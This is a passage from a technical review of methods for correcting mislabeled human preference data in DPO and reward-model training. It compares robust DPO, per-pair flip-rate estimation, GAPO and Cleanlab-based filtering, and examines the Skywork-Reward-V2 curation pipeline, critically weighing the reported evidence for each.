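The proof covers a simplified class of policies and assumes the flip rate is known and is the same for every pair. In practice, the researchers choose the rate by cross-validation, trying several values and testing each on data left out of training. A single rate works poorly for pooled batches with different flip rates. In the fourteen-batch example, a rate of 12% would correct the bad batch too little and the others slightly too much. A developer with a trusted test set for each batch could estimate separate rates. But at a 40% flip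 rate the loss becomes 3 L(recorded) − 2 L(reversed), so individual labels have large effects and training may become unstable.

An older method, conservative DPO, adds a share of the reversed loss, whereas the robust loss subtracts it. With that share set to 20%, conservative DPO stops widening a pair's margin once the policy's predicted probability for the recorded choice reaches 80%. The robust loss keeps widening the margin unless labels on similar pairs push the other way.

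*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on safety preferences without artificially flipping any labels. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, robust DPO had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO on all four language models, by 2 to 13 percentage points, while conservative DPO did worse than ordinary DPO on three. This is encouraging for the robust loss, but it doesn't show that the gain came from correcting wrong labels. The robust loss also pushes the model harder toward every recorded choice, which could have helped even if all the labels were right.

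### Errors that depend on the pair

Annotators probably make more mistakes on some pairs than others, so a uniform flip rate is a poor description of their errors. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip rate for each pair. Their loss is:

L = −ln[(1 − ε_x)p + ε_x(1 − p)]

Here p is the policy's predicted probability for the recorded choice, and ε_x is the estimated chance that the label on pair x is reversed. A small model estimates ε_x from the responses' lengths, their scores, and how predictable their text is to the policy. Training alternates between this model and the policy. If ε_x is above 50%, training moves the policy towards the response recorded as the loser.

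Xu and colleagues tested this method on UltraFeedback, using a simulated annotator that reversed labels according to features of each pair. With 40% of labels reversed, a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the method ranked 78.9% of unaltered test pairs correctly, compared with 65.0% for ordinary DPO and 66.6% for the best of the other methods. Its win rate against the starting model was 68.5%, compared with 56.1% for ordinary DPO. With no labels deliberately reversed, a smaller policy was 2.3 points more accurate than the best alternative, but its win rate was no better than ordinary DPO's.

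The large gains probably depend on how regular the simulated errors were, and human annotators are unlikely to be so predictable. The simulated annotator reversed a label whenever a formula's result passed a threshold, and the method used a formula of the same type to find the reversals. Although the researchers made the test harder by giving their method only the length features, accuracy was as high with 40% of labels reversed as with 20%, which suggests that the method had largely learned the rule.

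The method also can't learn that annotators wrongly favour the longer response, which is one of the most likely human errors. Its length features are the average length of the two responses and the size of the difference, so they don't show which response is longer. The method can still learn that labels are unreliable when the lengths differ greatly.

Cho and colleagues tested GAPO against random label flips and flips that favoured shorter responses. The table gives the accuracy of policies trained on HH-RLHF. Dr.DPO is an earlier variant of DPO designed for noisy labels.

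| Labels reversed | DPO | Dr.DPO | GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 20%, at random | 62.9% | 64.2% | 64.9% |
| 20%, favouring shorter responses | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 40%, favouring shorter responses | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

Dr.DPO helped against random flips but did worse than ordinary DPO, and slightly worse than guessing, when 20% of labels were reversed to favour shorter responses. GAPO did better, but its advantage over DPO disappeared when 40% of labels were reversed. It takes about twice as long per training step as the simpler method it builds on. A developer who doesn't know what kind of errors a batch contains could therefore make the policy worse by choosing a correction designed for random noise.

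### Is 39% of HH-RLHF wrong?

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate that 39% of HH-RLHF is noisy, but only 4% of HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2. They used Cleanlab, software that flags labels that look unlikely given a model's predictions. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF and 1,013 of 28,264 in HelpSteer. Pan and colleagues call the flagged share an estimated noise ratio, but they describe the flagged samples only as potentially noisy.

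The gap between the datasets may come largely from the form of their labels. HelpSteer and the two other datasets with low estimates (1% and 6%) contain ratings of individual responses. HH-RLHF and SHP (48%), which have the highest estimates, record choices between two responses. The paper's method scores responses individually, so the researchers would have had to turn each choice into two labels. They probably treated chosen responses as good and rejected ones as bad, since 321,600 is about twice the number of training pairs in HH-RLHF.

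That conversion can make correct choices look wrong, because a chosen response only has to be better than the other response in its pair. Suppose the quality of each response varies independently and annotators always choose the better one. The chosen response then has a 75% chance of being above median quality, and the rejected one has a 75% chance of being below it. A model that judged each response perfectly, but in isolation, would therefore contradict 25% of the labels. Cleanlab wouldn't necessarily flag all of these, because it takes the model's confidence into account, but it could still flag a high share of samples when annotators had made no mistakes.

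A low share doesn't prove the labels are right, either. If most annotators favour long responses, a model trained on their labels will learn to do the same, and Cleanlab may flag the careful minority's labels.

Pan and colleagues use the estimate to decide how much of the data to leave out. Their method compares each label with those on similar responses and removes the labels that fit worst. After they reversed 20% of the labels in HelpSteer, the method reduced the reward model's mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063. They tested it only on the three datasets with low estimates, so the results don't show whether leaving out 39% of HH-RLHF would improve a reward model. They also warn that the method may fail when errors follow a consistent pattern.

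### Curating millions of existing labels

The largest of these repair projects, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million for training. People carefully checked a small part of the data, and language models did most of the remaining checking.

The work began with eight cycles covering about a million pairs. Annotators checked some pairs using search engines, code execution and AI assistants, but had to make the final decision themselves. The researchers trained a reward model on labels from language models and tested it on the human-checked pairs. They then retrieved unchecked pairs similar to the checked ones, retrieving more when the reward model had been wrong or less confident. They retrieved eight for each wrong prediction, four for a correct prediction with 60% confidence, and one for a correct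 prediction with 90% confidence. Several language models labeled these pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples.

The researchers filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs automatically. They kept a pair without relabeling it if the best reward model confidently predicted its existing label. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked data, also helped select pairs.

One of the resulting reward models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also tested removing parts of the process, and report that both the careful curation and the amount of data contributed to the results. The comparison with earlier models doesn't show how much each contributed, and the underlying language models also differ.

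The procedure is better at finding a reward model's weaknesses than at finding errors that the whole system shares. If the reward model and the language models all favour confident answers, the automatic filter will keep labels that favour confidence. The human-checked pairs should expose some of this, but they aren't a fully independent test because the researchers used them to choose the best reward model, decide which new pairs to collect and guide the language models' labels. The researchers kept a separate human-labeled set for occasional checks, but its results didn't determine what they did next.

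The eight cycles also differ from rounds of RLHF because no policy was learning from the reward model and writing the next responses. The project supports checking and relabeling a large collection of existing labels, but it doesn't test whether such repairs can keep up with a changing policy. A developer could still choose pairs the same way, using the reward model's mistakes on a trusted test set to decide which labels people should check next.
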